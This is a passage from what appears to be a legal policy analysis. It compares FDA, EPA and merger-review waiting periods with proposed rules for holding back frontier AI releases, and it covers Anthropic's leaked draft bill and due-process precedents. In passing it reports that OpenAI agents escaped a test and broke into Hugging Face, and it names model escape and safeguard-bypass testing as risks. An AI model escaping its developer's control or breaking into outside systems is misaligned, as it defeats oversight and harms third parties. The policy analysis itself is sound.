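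FDA staff must normally try to settle a problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. They may order the hold by telephone with a brief explanation, but the head of the responsible division must then send written reasons within 30 days. The statute also requires the FDA to specify the information it relied on. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic much less than that in June.

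When the company has fixed the problem, it sends a complete response and asks the FDA to lift the hold. The FDA must answer in writing, with reasons, within 30 days. If it misses this second deadline, the hold stays in place, because the regulation forbids the company to proceed until the FDA tells it the hold is over. So once the FDA has objected, a missed deadline no longer lets the trial go ahead. Under its user-fee agreement with the industry, the FDA aims to meet the second deadline 90% of the time.

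Holds are fairly uncommon. Two FDA officials, Lapteva and Pariser (2016), found that the agency's drug centre had put on hold about 9% of the roughly 1,400 new applications it received in 2013. That figure covers one year and one part of the FDA, and it leaves out problems that companies fixed after a phone call during the review. Still, it suggests that an agency can work to a short deadline without objecting to everything it is unsure about.

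The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EPA, because the FDA has more money, a longer tradition of demanding data, and an easier decision at this stage. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, an ethics board has to approve it separately, and the FDA can impose a hold later if something goes wrong. Selling the drug still requires the FDA's approval.

### Who has to produce the evidence

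A drug company must do substantial testing before it files, but a chemical company generally has to submit only what it already knows or can reasonably find out. EPA therefore often lacks data when it begins a review, and it fills the gaps with computer models and data on similar chemicals. One manufacturer complained to GAO that EPA would not identify the similar chemicals it had used, which made the assessment impossible to check.

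Both agencies can object because evidence is missing. Under the more careful of the two AI clauses discussed earlier, the Office could not, because it would need test results to object. If Calder runs no biological tests and the Office can't arrange its own within 45 days, Calder may release the model on day 46. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports an alarming result would therefore be worse off than one that does not test.

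Congress could solve this by copying the FDA's fourth ground and letting the Office object when a notice lacks a required test. The Office would have to publish the list of tests in advance, or it could use "insufficient information" as an excuse to stop any model. That has arguably happened with chemicals. Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 findings of "not likely" risk in roughly the first half of 2026, and EPA found that all the other chemicals and uses it finished reviewing may present an unreasonable risk.

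### Suing over a missed deadline

If an agency does not decide, the company can sue over the delay under section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court set the limits of this remedy in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004). Environmental groups wanted a judge to make the Bureau of Land Management protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. Congress had told the Bureau not to let such land lose its wilderness character, but had not told it how. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court may compel only a discrete action that the law requires. If the agency has discretion over the content of its decision, a court may order it to decide but not tell it what to decide.

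A duty to rule on Calder's notice within 45 days would easily pass that test, but a duty to "promote the safe development of AI" would not. If Calder won, it would get only an order requiring the Office to decide, and the Office could comply by objecting.

Even a clear deadline does not guarantee that a court will order a late agency to act. Many courts apply the six factors from Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington known as TRAC. A judge starts by asking whether the time the agency has taken is reasonable, and gives weight to any timetable that Congress set. The judge then considers whether human health is at stake or only money, what other work the agency would have to put aside, and how much the delay harms the people waiting. Under the last factor, a judge can find the delay unreasonable even if the agency did not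 act in bad faith.

The fourth of these, the agency's other work, often defeats the claim. In re Barr Laboratories (1991) concerned a generic drug maker whose applications the FDA had not decided within the 180 days Congress allowed. The same appeals court agreed that the FDA was breaking the law, but refused to order faster action because the FDA had limited staff and putting Barr first would only have delayed Barr's competitors. An Office with forty late notices would make the same argument against Calder.

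Some courts are stricter about missed deadlines. In Forest Guardians v. Babbitt (1999), a case about protected habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, the federal appeals court in Denver held that when an agency misses a firm deadline set by Congress, the judge must order it to act, even if it says it lacks the money. Calder would prefer to sue in Denver for that reason, if it could.

TSCA has its own provision for suing EPA over a duty it has failed to perform, but the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice first. Recent cases about chemicals already on the market suggest that such a suit would not make EPA act soon enough to help Calder. EPA missed a December 2025 deadline to propose a rule on old uses of asbestos, and a campaign group sued in April 2026. In June EPA said it would propose the rule by June 2027, relying on a power to extend its deadlines. In another case, brought in 2023,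 EPA agreed to a court-supervised schedule that required it to finish eleven risk evaluations in 2026. By the end of June it had finished one.

### Choosing a default for AI

If the Office has not finished testing Calder's model by the deadline, the FDA's rule would let Calder release it the next day. Under TSCA as it now stands, Calder would have to keep waiting. It might get its filing fee back, and it could sue, but the lawsuit would take longer than the model's useful life.

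If the agency's silence permits release, delay hurts the agency, which loses its chance to object and has to explain itself if the model does harm. It also hurts the public, who suffer that harm. If silence forbids release, delay hurts Calder, which loses sales and may lose its lead. One would expect an agency to be more punctual when delay hurts the agency itself, and the FDA's record is some evidence of this. The evidence from EPA is more mixed. An agency without enough toxicologists will be late under either rule, and GAO found that EPA also missed nearly all its deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market, which stay on sale while EPA is late.

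Each default also lets an administration get the outcome it wants by doing nothing. If silence permits release, a White House that dislikes the law can leave the Office without staff, and every model will go through. If silence forbids release, officials who dislike a particular developer can ignore its notice and never issue an objection that a judge could review. The second danger seems at least as serious for AI, where the government may simultaneously be a company's regulator, customer and opponent in court.

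The case for barring release when the Office misses its deadline is strongest for published weights, which nobody can recall. The FDA can let a trial begin by default because it can stop the trial later, and the Office could likewise shut off a hosted model if Congress gave it that power. Congress could therefore let a developer release a hosted model once the deadline passes but require the Office's approval before a developer publishes weights. The Office would also have fewer reviews than EPA, which gets about 200 chemical notices a year, because only a few companies train frontier models, although each model would take far more work to test.

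If Congress prefers to let any model be released when the Office has not acted by the deadline, a duty in the 1976 Act is worth copying. EPA had to publish its reasons when it took no action against a significant new use of a chemical, though the company could proceed before they were published. With a similar duty, the Office would have to state publicly whether it had tested Calder's model and found nothing wrong, or had never tested it.

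## Merger review and Anthropic's draft bill, where a judge decides

The EPA and the FDA can stop a product by their own order, and a company that disagrees has to go to court. For large mergers, Congress instead requires the companies to notify the government and wait, but the antitrust agencies have to persuade a federal judge if they want to stop the deal. In October 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill that would also require the government to go to a judge before it could block an AI model.

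### How the merger window works

Until 1976, companies could complete a merger before the government had time to challenge it. El Paso Natural Gas bought a potential competitor in 1957, and the government needed 17 years of litigation to separate the two firms. After that long, merged companies have often combined their staff, plants and customers, leaving little to separate. Publishing model weights is even harder to reverse.

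The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 addresses this by making companies wait before they close a deal. In 2026 it applies to deals worth more than $133.9 million, a figure the FTC adjusts every year. For deals below about $535 million, it applies only if the companies themselves are also above a certain size. The buyer and seller each send a form and internal documents about competition to the FTC and the Justice Department, and one of the two agencies reviews the deal.

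The filings start a 30-day waiting period, or 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to shareholders. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may close the deal when it ends. Most deals get no further scrutiny. In fiscal year 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals, and the agencies opened in-depth investigations of 37, or about 2%.

An in-depth investigation begins with a second request, a demand for more documents and data that can run to millions of pages. It extends the standstill until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Compliance usually takes months, and a full investigation often takes about a year. Companies also give the agencies extra time voluntarily because, like chemical companies dealing with EPA, they fear that a hurried agency will object. A buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which restarts the initial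 30 days, and companies facing a second request usually promise not to close for some weeks after they comply. But if an antitrust agency runs out of time, the standstill ends and the agency has to sue or let the deal close.

Companies that close a merger early face a civil penalty of more than $53,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers took control of the seller's drilling and customer contracts during the waiting period. A penalty of that size would hardly deter a frontier developer. If Calder released its model on the first day of a 45-day window, it would owe about $2.4 million at the merger rate, which a large laboratory can earn in an hour or two.

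To block a deal, the FTC asks a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which keeps the companies apart while the FTC holds its own hearing on whether the merger is legal. The Justice Department brings its whole case in court. When either agency certifies that the matter is urgent, the Act requires the court to assign a judge immediately and hold a hearing as soon as practicable. The court can rule quickly. On 12 June 2023, the FTC asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, and she heard five days of evidence and refused within a month. The FTC appealed and lost in May 2025. The first ruling usually settles the matter, because companies tend to abandon a blocked deal and agencies tend to drop a case they have lost.

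The end of the waiting period doesn't make a merger lawful. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in 2020 to undo the purchase. It lost in November 2025, but the earlier review had not barred the suit. Congress could include the same rule in an AI statute, so that even if 45 days passed without an objection, the agency could still act against Calder if someone later discovered that its model was dangerous.

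Congress let the FTC require any information on its merger notification form that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging the merger. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form, which it expected to add 68 hours of work to the average filing, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. A federal judge in Texas threw out the new form in February 2026 because the FTC had not shown that its benefits justified the burden. In March the appeals court in New Orleans refused to keep the form in force during the FTC's appeal. A developer could challenge an AI notice in the same way if Congress left its contents entirely to the Office. Congress could avoid most of that risk by listing the essential contents in the statute, such as the test results and the release plan.

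### The draft Anthropic circulated

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft was a legislative version of the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) released in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took the thresholds from California law.

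Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, so an evaluator that saw an alarming result halfway through a two-month assessment might have no duty to report it until the end.

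Commerce alone could not stop the model. It would have to petition the federal district court in Washington and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said Commerce would also have to explain why no alternative to a block would prevent the catastrophe. The blogger thezvi collected his comments, among others, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

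The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities. thezvi quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Both statements could be true of export controls, because Commerce runs them and the bar applies to other agencies. If so, Commerce might still be able, without going to a judge, to send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Congress would need to say in the bill whether Commerce could do that.

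Like merger law, Anthropic's draft requires a judge, but it has no reported waiting period before release. Merging companies must wait while the agencies investigate and prepare for court. Under the draft, Commerce might receive an evaluator's warning on Thursday and still be writing its petition when Calder posted the weights on Friday, after which a court order would come too late.

The imminence requirement causes another problem. Suppose Calder's model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody is yet known to be trying. Someone would still have to choose to do it, buy equipment and spend months in a laboratory. Calder could argue that no attack is imminent, and by the time Commerce could prove otherwise, the attacker would already have the instructions. The Clayton Act, by contrast, prohibits a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and judges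 apply it to deals that would raise prices years later.

### Praise, criticism and a promised revision

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier laboratories had. He still thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let an agency issue the order to stop a model. Hashim thought the draft improved on that bill in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Cimino pointed out that the draft would also let a judge halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, which even thezvi, a harsh critic of the draft, considered a big improvement.

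Much of the criticism concerned the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Commerce could not set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had recognized this danger in June, when it suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators, and that agencies rate them and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. As reported, the October draft includes none of these measures.

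The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would make it harder than it is today to get an order against a dangerous model. He has a point about the states, because eight of them were already suing OpenAI in October to stop further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, as thezvi noted, though it is far from certain that a court would grant such an order. The comparison is less clear at the federal level, because no statute now gives Commerce a dedicated way to ask a judge to stop a model sold only to Americans.

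Critics also disputed the harm thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Those incidents include the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A court might still be able to act under the draft, because the test concerns the risk of such harm and a near miss may be good evidence of risk. But Commerce would have to prove how much worse the incident could have been.

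The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* pointed out that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. This is a conflict of interest, because Anthropic benefits if it is hard to block a model, and it had already used its influence over legislation. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report in July that disagreements with the company had held up a bipartisan Senate bill, and described Commerce's injunction powers as part of the dispute. But the government had also shut off Anthropic's models in June without giving the company written evidence. Bullock allowed that someone who took safety seriously might still weaken the shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked one company could easily abuse that power. This concern supports requiring a judge more than it supports letting evaluators certify themselves.

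Within days, Cimino said the language on state law was "not precise enough", and Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino also accepted that the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that the government would never use the power, and said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

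The closest thing to a later version of the bill is an outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and that federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Both are substantial changes from the October draft. Amodei also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. That would be a true standstill, but it would apply to research inside the company, not to release. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day version itself. Critics still wanted more, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quoted Representative Greg Casar calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

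### Why Congress has to write the injunction test

If Congress requires the Office to ask a judge for an order, it also needs to specify when the judge should grant it. The Supreme Court held in Starbucks v. McKinney (2024) that courts must apply the traditional four-factor test for preliminary injunctions unless Congress clearly directs otherwise.

Starbucks fired several workers at a Memphis shop who were organizing a union and had invited a television crew in after hours. The National Labor Relations Board began a case against the company and asked a federal judge to order it to rehire them while the case was pending. The statute allowed any temporary relief the judge considered "just and proper". The lower courts first asked whether the Board had reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, which in practice required little more than a non-frivolous legal theory. They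 then asked whether an order would be just and proper, and ruled for the Board.

All nine justices agreed that this was too easy. Justice Thomas wrote that when Congress authorizes an injunction, judges apply the ordinary test unless Congress has clearly replaced it. Under that test the party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
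- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

Justice Jackson objected to part of the reasoning because she thought the majority had given too little weight to Congress's decision to put the Board, not the courts, in charge of labour disputes.

The ordinary test suits AI badly because its second requirement is that irreparable harm be likely. Suppose the Office's best estimate is that Calder's model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, which most people would consider ample reason to wait. But an attack with a 5% chance isn't likely, and the Supreme Court held in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008) that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. A judge could believe everything the Office said and still refuse the order. Anthropic's draft is better here because Commerce would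 have to prove only a foreseeable risk of mass harm, not that the harm is likely. Congress would still have to specify how large the risk must be.

Congress has written its own tests for injunctions before. For the FTC, including in merger cases, it told judges to weigh the equities, consider how likely the FTC is to win in the end, and decide whether an injunction would be in the public interest. The FTC does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. Congress can also go further and do the weighing itself. In Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save the snail darter, a small fish, because Congress had decided in the Endangered Species Act that protecting endangered species came first.

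An AI statute might provide:

"The court shall prohibit the release for up to 180 days if the Office shows that the model would probably give substantial help to a person without specialist training in making a biological or chemical weapon, and that the developer's safeguards do not prevent this. The Office need not show that an attack is likely or imminent."

Under this wording, the judge would decide what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, and tests can help answer both questions. Congress would already have decided that such a model should not be on sale.

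The words "without deference" change less than critics of the draft suggest. An agency that sues normally has to prove its facts like any other plaintiff, and in Starbucks the Court refused to defer to the preliminary view of the Board's lawyers. Calvin's other complaint is stronger. He noted that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. A judge would probably consider both anyway as part of the public interest, but Calder's lawyers would argue that Congress had left out the second on purpose.

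### Agency order or court order

An agency can act faster than a judge, but a judge can also act quickly. Commerce shut off Fable within hours. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks, without hearing the other side. The order can last 14 days and can usually be renewed once. Cimino compared the draft to workplace safety law, under which the Labor Department asks a court to stop an imminent danger. In reply, thezvi noted that the department can get a temporary order there without notice to the employer, and argued that dangerous models need the same treatment, with arguments heard after the order. That is right for an emergency, and a judge can issue such an order if the government has its papers ready and Congress has set a clear test.

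The choice matters more for the burden of proof. Suppose again that the Office's trial with novices found Calder's model dangerous and Calder's own trial did not. If the Office issues the order itself, Calder has to sue, and the order probably survives and keeps the model off the market, because the judge asks only whether the Office acted reasonably. If the Office has to ask the judge for an order, the judge decides which trial is more convincing. If she can't tell, the government has not proved its case, and Calder can sell the model.

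Few judges could assess those trials unaided. An agency should make fewer technical mistakes if it has biologists and engineers on its staff. But judges already handle difficult evidence in merger cases, where each side's economists present rival models of future prices, and judges can appoint their own experts. Sending every AI case to the court in Washington, as Anthropic proposed, would also let its judges gain some experience. Still, a judge who sees one such case in three years will know less than a competent Office that sees ten a year.

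The need for secrecy is another reason to let the agency decide, because court hearings are normally public and one about a jailbreak could teach people to use it. But judges close the courtroom in merger trials to protect trade secrets, and they can read classified material in private, as the judges who approve foreign intelligence surveillance do every week. Calder could not respond to classified material it had not seen, but the same would be true if the agency issued the order.

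The best argument for having a judge decide is that it makes political misuse harder. An official who wants to punish a company can sign an order in an afternoon and give his reasons later or not at all. If he has to petition a court, he must show evidence to a judge the President cannot fire. He can still threaten to file a petition, and a company may give in to avoid months of uncertainty, as many merging companies do.

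A judge offers much less protection against an administration that declines to act. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying its rival Juniper Networks, then settled days before the trial. In July, the department fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, later alleged that well-connected lobbyists had secured the settlement, which the department denied. If only Commerce may ask a court to stop a model, a developer with friends in the White House needs to persuade only one department not to file. Congress could reduce this danger by also letting a second agency or a state attorney general file the petition.

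A 45-day standstill makes a court order much more practical, because the Office can test the model, prepare its case and get a hearing before an irreversible release. Congress would need to extend the standstill until the judge rules, or Calder could release the model on day 46, before the hearing is finished.

An agency order is most useful for models already on sale, or when an alarming result arrives just before the window closes. For such emergencies, Anthropic's June framework proposed letting an agency impose a provisional remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Accounts of the October draft do not mention this provision. It would let the government act quickly while still requiring it to prove its case. Thirty days would be a realistic limit, since the judge in the Microsoft case took slightly less than that to hear the evidence and rule on a $69 billion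 merger.

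## The Ralls case and due process for a delayed firm

A provisional order takes effect before the company can respond. The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee protects companies as well as people, but the required hearing can range from a trial to an exchange of letters, and it can sometimes come after the government has acted. The closest precedent for a hold on an AI model is Ralls, a 2014 decision about wind farms in which officials cited national security and told the owner almost nothing.

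### Four wind farms near a Navy bombing zone

In March 2012, the Ralls Corporation bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in north-central Oregon. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals who held senior posts at Sany, a Chinese manufacturer whose turbines Ralls planned to install. The sites lay in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for low-level training and bombing. Ralls moved one wind farm at the Navy's urging, but the new site was still inside the restricted area. Other foreign-owned turbines already stood nearby.

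The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of senior officials led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national-security risks. Ralls notified the committee in June, three months after the purchase, because the Defense Department was about to trigger a review. Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation. On 25 July, the committee ordered Ralls to stop building, clear the sites and stay away. A second order on 2 August also barred Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations. Ralls also had to give the committee ten business days to object to any sale. On 28 September, President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the companies within 90 days. Nobody had told Ralls why its wind farms were a threat or shown it any evidence.

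Ralls sued, even though under the statute the President's actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review". The trial judge ruled that this clause did not bar the due process claim but dismissed the claim anyway, partly because Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the President might block the deal. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed. Judge Henderson held that the clause barred review of the President's decision to block the deal but not of the procedure he had followed to reach it, because Congress had not clearly ruled out constitutional claims. A similar clause in an AI statute would probably not stop Calder from challenging the procedure, even if it stopped the firm from disputing how dangerous the model was.

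Henderson held that, before the President acted, Ralls had a right to notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls's presentation to the committee was not enough because the company had to guess what worried the officials. National security justified withholding only the classified evidence. Ralls also did not have to show that a better procedure would have changed the President's mind.

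The court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but left Obama's order in place. The parties settled in 2015. If Calder won on the same ground, the Office would have to hand over its unclassified test results and consider Calder's reply, but it could then reimpose the ban.

*Ralls* also makes it easier to challenge a short hold. The committee's August order lasted only 57 days before the President replaced it, and courts normally dismiss a case about an order that no longer exists. They make an exception if such orders usually end before anyone can fully litigate them and the same company may well face another. The D.C. Circuit generally treats anything under two years as too short. Calder could therefore pursue its case after a 60-day hold ended if it planned to release more models. It would not recover its lost sales, but it might get a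 better procedure in any later hold.

### Whether an unreleased model counts

Due process applies only if the government takes away liberty or property, so Calder would first have to identify what it had lost. In Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a state university in Wisconsin, and the university declined to renew it without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing. A person has a property interest in a benefit only if an existing rule or contract gives them "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and Roth's contract gave him no claim to a job after the first year.

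Calder would have little trouble showing a property interest in a model already on sale. It has contracts with customers, which courts treat as property, and a business that was lawful when it began. The Office might argue that Calder launched the model knowing a suspension was possible. The government made much the same argument in *Ralls*, and the court answered that the possibility of the government later taking away Ralls's property rights did not weaken them.

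A due process claim is harder to make for an unreleased model. Calder owns the weights and keeps them during the standstill, so it has to claim a right to release them. Ralls already owned the wind-farm companies outright when the government intervened. Henderson distinguished Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), in which a company's claim on Iranian assets had depended from the start on a licence the government could revoke. The Office could argue that permission to release a model is equally conditional, and that until the window closes Calder has only a hope of releasing it, like Roth's hope of being rehired.

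The wording of the statute would probably decide whether Calder has a claim of entitlement. If a developer may release its model after 45 days unless the Office makes a specified finding, Calder has a good claim, because the Office must allow the release if the evidence doesn't support that finding. If the Office may approve any release it considers in the public interest, Calder's claim is hardly better than Roth's. So the specific standard that helps the Office under the major questions doctrine would also give developers a stronger right to a hearing.

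Calder could also argue that the Office had taken its liberty. Under the stigma-plus test, a company may claim a hearing if the government both damages its reputation and changes its legal rights. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, won on this ground in August 2026. The Pentagon had put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some federal contracts, and showed it the evidence only afterwards. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia ruled that Hesai did not need to name any contract it had hoped to win. If the Office announced that Calder's model could help people make pathogens and banned its sale, Calder would suffer both kinds of harm even if it had no customers yet.

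The standstill does not require a hearing for each developer. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), the Court held that a Denver landowner had no right to be heard before Colorado raised the valuation of all property in the city by 40%. People protect themselves against a general rule mainly by voting. Congress can therefore make every frontier developer wait 45 days, but Calder has a right to a hearing once the Office singles out its model.

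### Weighing a 60-day hold

The Supreme Court set the test for how much process the government must provide in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after deciding, largely from written medical reports, that he could work again. He could get a full hearing only afterwards, and that typically took more than a year. The Court upheld the procedure after weighing three factors:

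- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguard.

It helped the government that doctors' reports are fairly reliable and that Eldridge would receive back pay if he won.

Suppose Calder's model is on sale and earns $10 million a day. The Office believes the safeguards have failed and wants to suspend the model for 60 days, which would cost Calder $600 million. Calder could not recover that money if the Office turned out to be wrong, because a court can set aside an order under the APA but cannot award damages under it. Suppose also that one in five such suspensions is a mistake, and that a ten-day hearing would catch half the mistakes without ever clearing a dangerous model.

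Without a hearing, mistaken holds cost Calder an average of $120 million, or one-fifth of $600 million. A hearing before the hold prevents half of them, reducing the average to $60 million. If the Office instead suspends the model first and holds the hearing within the first ten days, each mistake found at the hearing still costs Calder $100 million. This happens in one case in ten, so it adds $10 million and brings the average to $70 million. If the decision doesn't come until day 45, the average is $105 million. Holding the hearing before the hold rather than immediately after it therefore saves Calder only $10 million on average, while delaying the later decision from day 10 to day 45 adds $35 million.

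Holding the hearing first also costs the public. The Office is right in four cases out of five, and in those cases a dangerous model stays on sale for ten more days. If each of those days carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the delay costs the public an average of $80 million per case across all five. That is far more than Calder's $10 million, so the Office should act first. If the daily chance is one in 100,000, the average cost to the public is only $800,000, and the Office should hear Calder first. The two costs are equal when the daily chance is about one in 8,000.

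Judges weigh these considerations without doing the arithmetic, and nobody would have such good figures anyway. They may give less weight to a company's profits than to a disabled man's income. The second factor probably helps Calder most. A test of whether someone can get past a model's safeguards is newer and easier to dispute than a medical examination, and the developer may know something the tester missed, such as that an older model gives the same answer. An exchange of letters over three days could catch that kind of mistake with little burden.

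### When the government may act first

In an emergency, the government can act before it holds a hearing. A strip-mining statute required federal inspectors to close a mine immediately if it endangered the public or was about to cause significant environmental harm. The owner could ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Department had to answer within five days. A closure order generally expired after 30 days unless officials had held a public hearing at or near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld these closures in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981) because delay could be dangerous, the statute gave inspectors standards to apply, and an owner could get a mistake corrected quickly.

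A later hearing is no use if the penalty has already ended. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York racing officials suspended John Barchi, a harness-horse trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court agreed that the test justified suspending him without a prior hearing. But state law set no date for the later hearing and gave the board 30 days after it to decide, so he would probably have served the whole suspension before a ruling. The Court held that this violated due process. A 60-day hold on Calder's model with no date set for the hearing would have the same problem.

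The Court allowed a longer wait in FDIC v. Mallen (1988). A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements, and the federal bank regulator suspended him. The statute gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60. The Court accepted a delay of up to 90 days, mainly because a grand jury independent of the regulator had already found probable cause. If the Office relied only on its own engineers, it would have a weaker case for making Calder wait that long, but confirmation from an outside laboratory would help.

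Congress could combine these safeguards for a model already on sale. The Office could suspend the model at once, but it would have to give written reasons the same day, answer any request for relief within five days and hold a hearing within 30. The suspension would then lapse unless the Office renewed it.

The government has less need to act before hearing from a firm if the model has not been released. Garcia wrote in *Hesai* that an agency may postpone notice and the company's chance to respond only if it shows a particular reason for the delay. The Pentagon claimed that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to foreign governments, but it did not explain how this applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list. Garcia contrasted this with a 1974 case in which officials seized a yacht without warning because its holder could otherwise have moved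 or hidden it.

Model weights are rather like the yacht. If Calder learned on Monday that the Office would ban publication on Friday, it could publish the weights on Tuesday. But if Calder is under a standstill, publishing them would be illegal, and the Office can use the 45 days to show Calder the evidence and consider its reply. A developer might still publish illegally, but the Office would need some reason to expect that before it skipped the hearing.

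### Suspending a permission already given

Section 558(c) of the APA gives licence holders an additional protection. Before suspending or revoking a licence, an agency must normally tell the holder in writing which facts may justify doing so and give it an opportunity to comply. That could let Calder repair a safeguard and keep selling, whereas the Constitution guarantees it only a chance to argue its case. The agency may skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

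It is unclear whether a model that has passed through an objection window has a licence. The APA defines a licence broadly, to include an agency's approval or any "other form of permission". If the Office wrote to Calder that it had no objection, the letter would probably count. If the 45 days ran out without a letter, the Office could argue that Congress had allowed the release and that the agency had given no permission that could be revoked. Congress could avoid this argument by applying section 558(c) to every model that completes the window.

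The public-safety exception matters more in practice, because the Office would nearly always suspend a model for safety reasons. For the warning requirement to have any effect, Congress would have to specify when the Office could omit the warning, for example when someone was already using the model in an attack. The section could not have helped Anthropic in June because Congress had exempted export controls from it.

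### Evidence the company cannot see

The rule in *Ralls* gives a company little protection if the important evidence is classified. If the Office used the classified testing process set up under the President's June order, it might comply with *Ralls* by giving Calder a page of generalities, and it would have an incentive to classify more than necessary.

The federal appeals court in San Francisco required more in Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury (2011), a case in which the government froze an Oregon charity's assets, partly on secret evidence. The court held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The charity still lost on that point because the court concluded that better procedure would not have changed the result.

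Both measures could work for AI. A summary might include the finding that testers had obtained working attack code for a certain kind of industrial controller in 7 of 50 attempts, but not the code itself. Calder could then check whether other models matched that result. Some developers also have staff who could see the full results. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting, according to the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A new company could not get one within a 45-day window.

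Since 2018, Congress has allowed judges to read classified files in private when someone challenges the committee that stopped Ralls. A judge who did the same in Calder's case could check that the evidence exists and that the summary is fair, but would be less likely than Calder's engineers to notice a badly designed test.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

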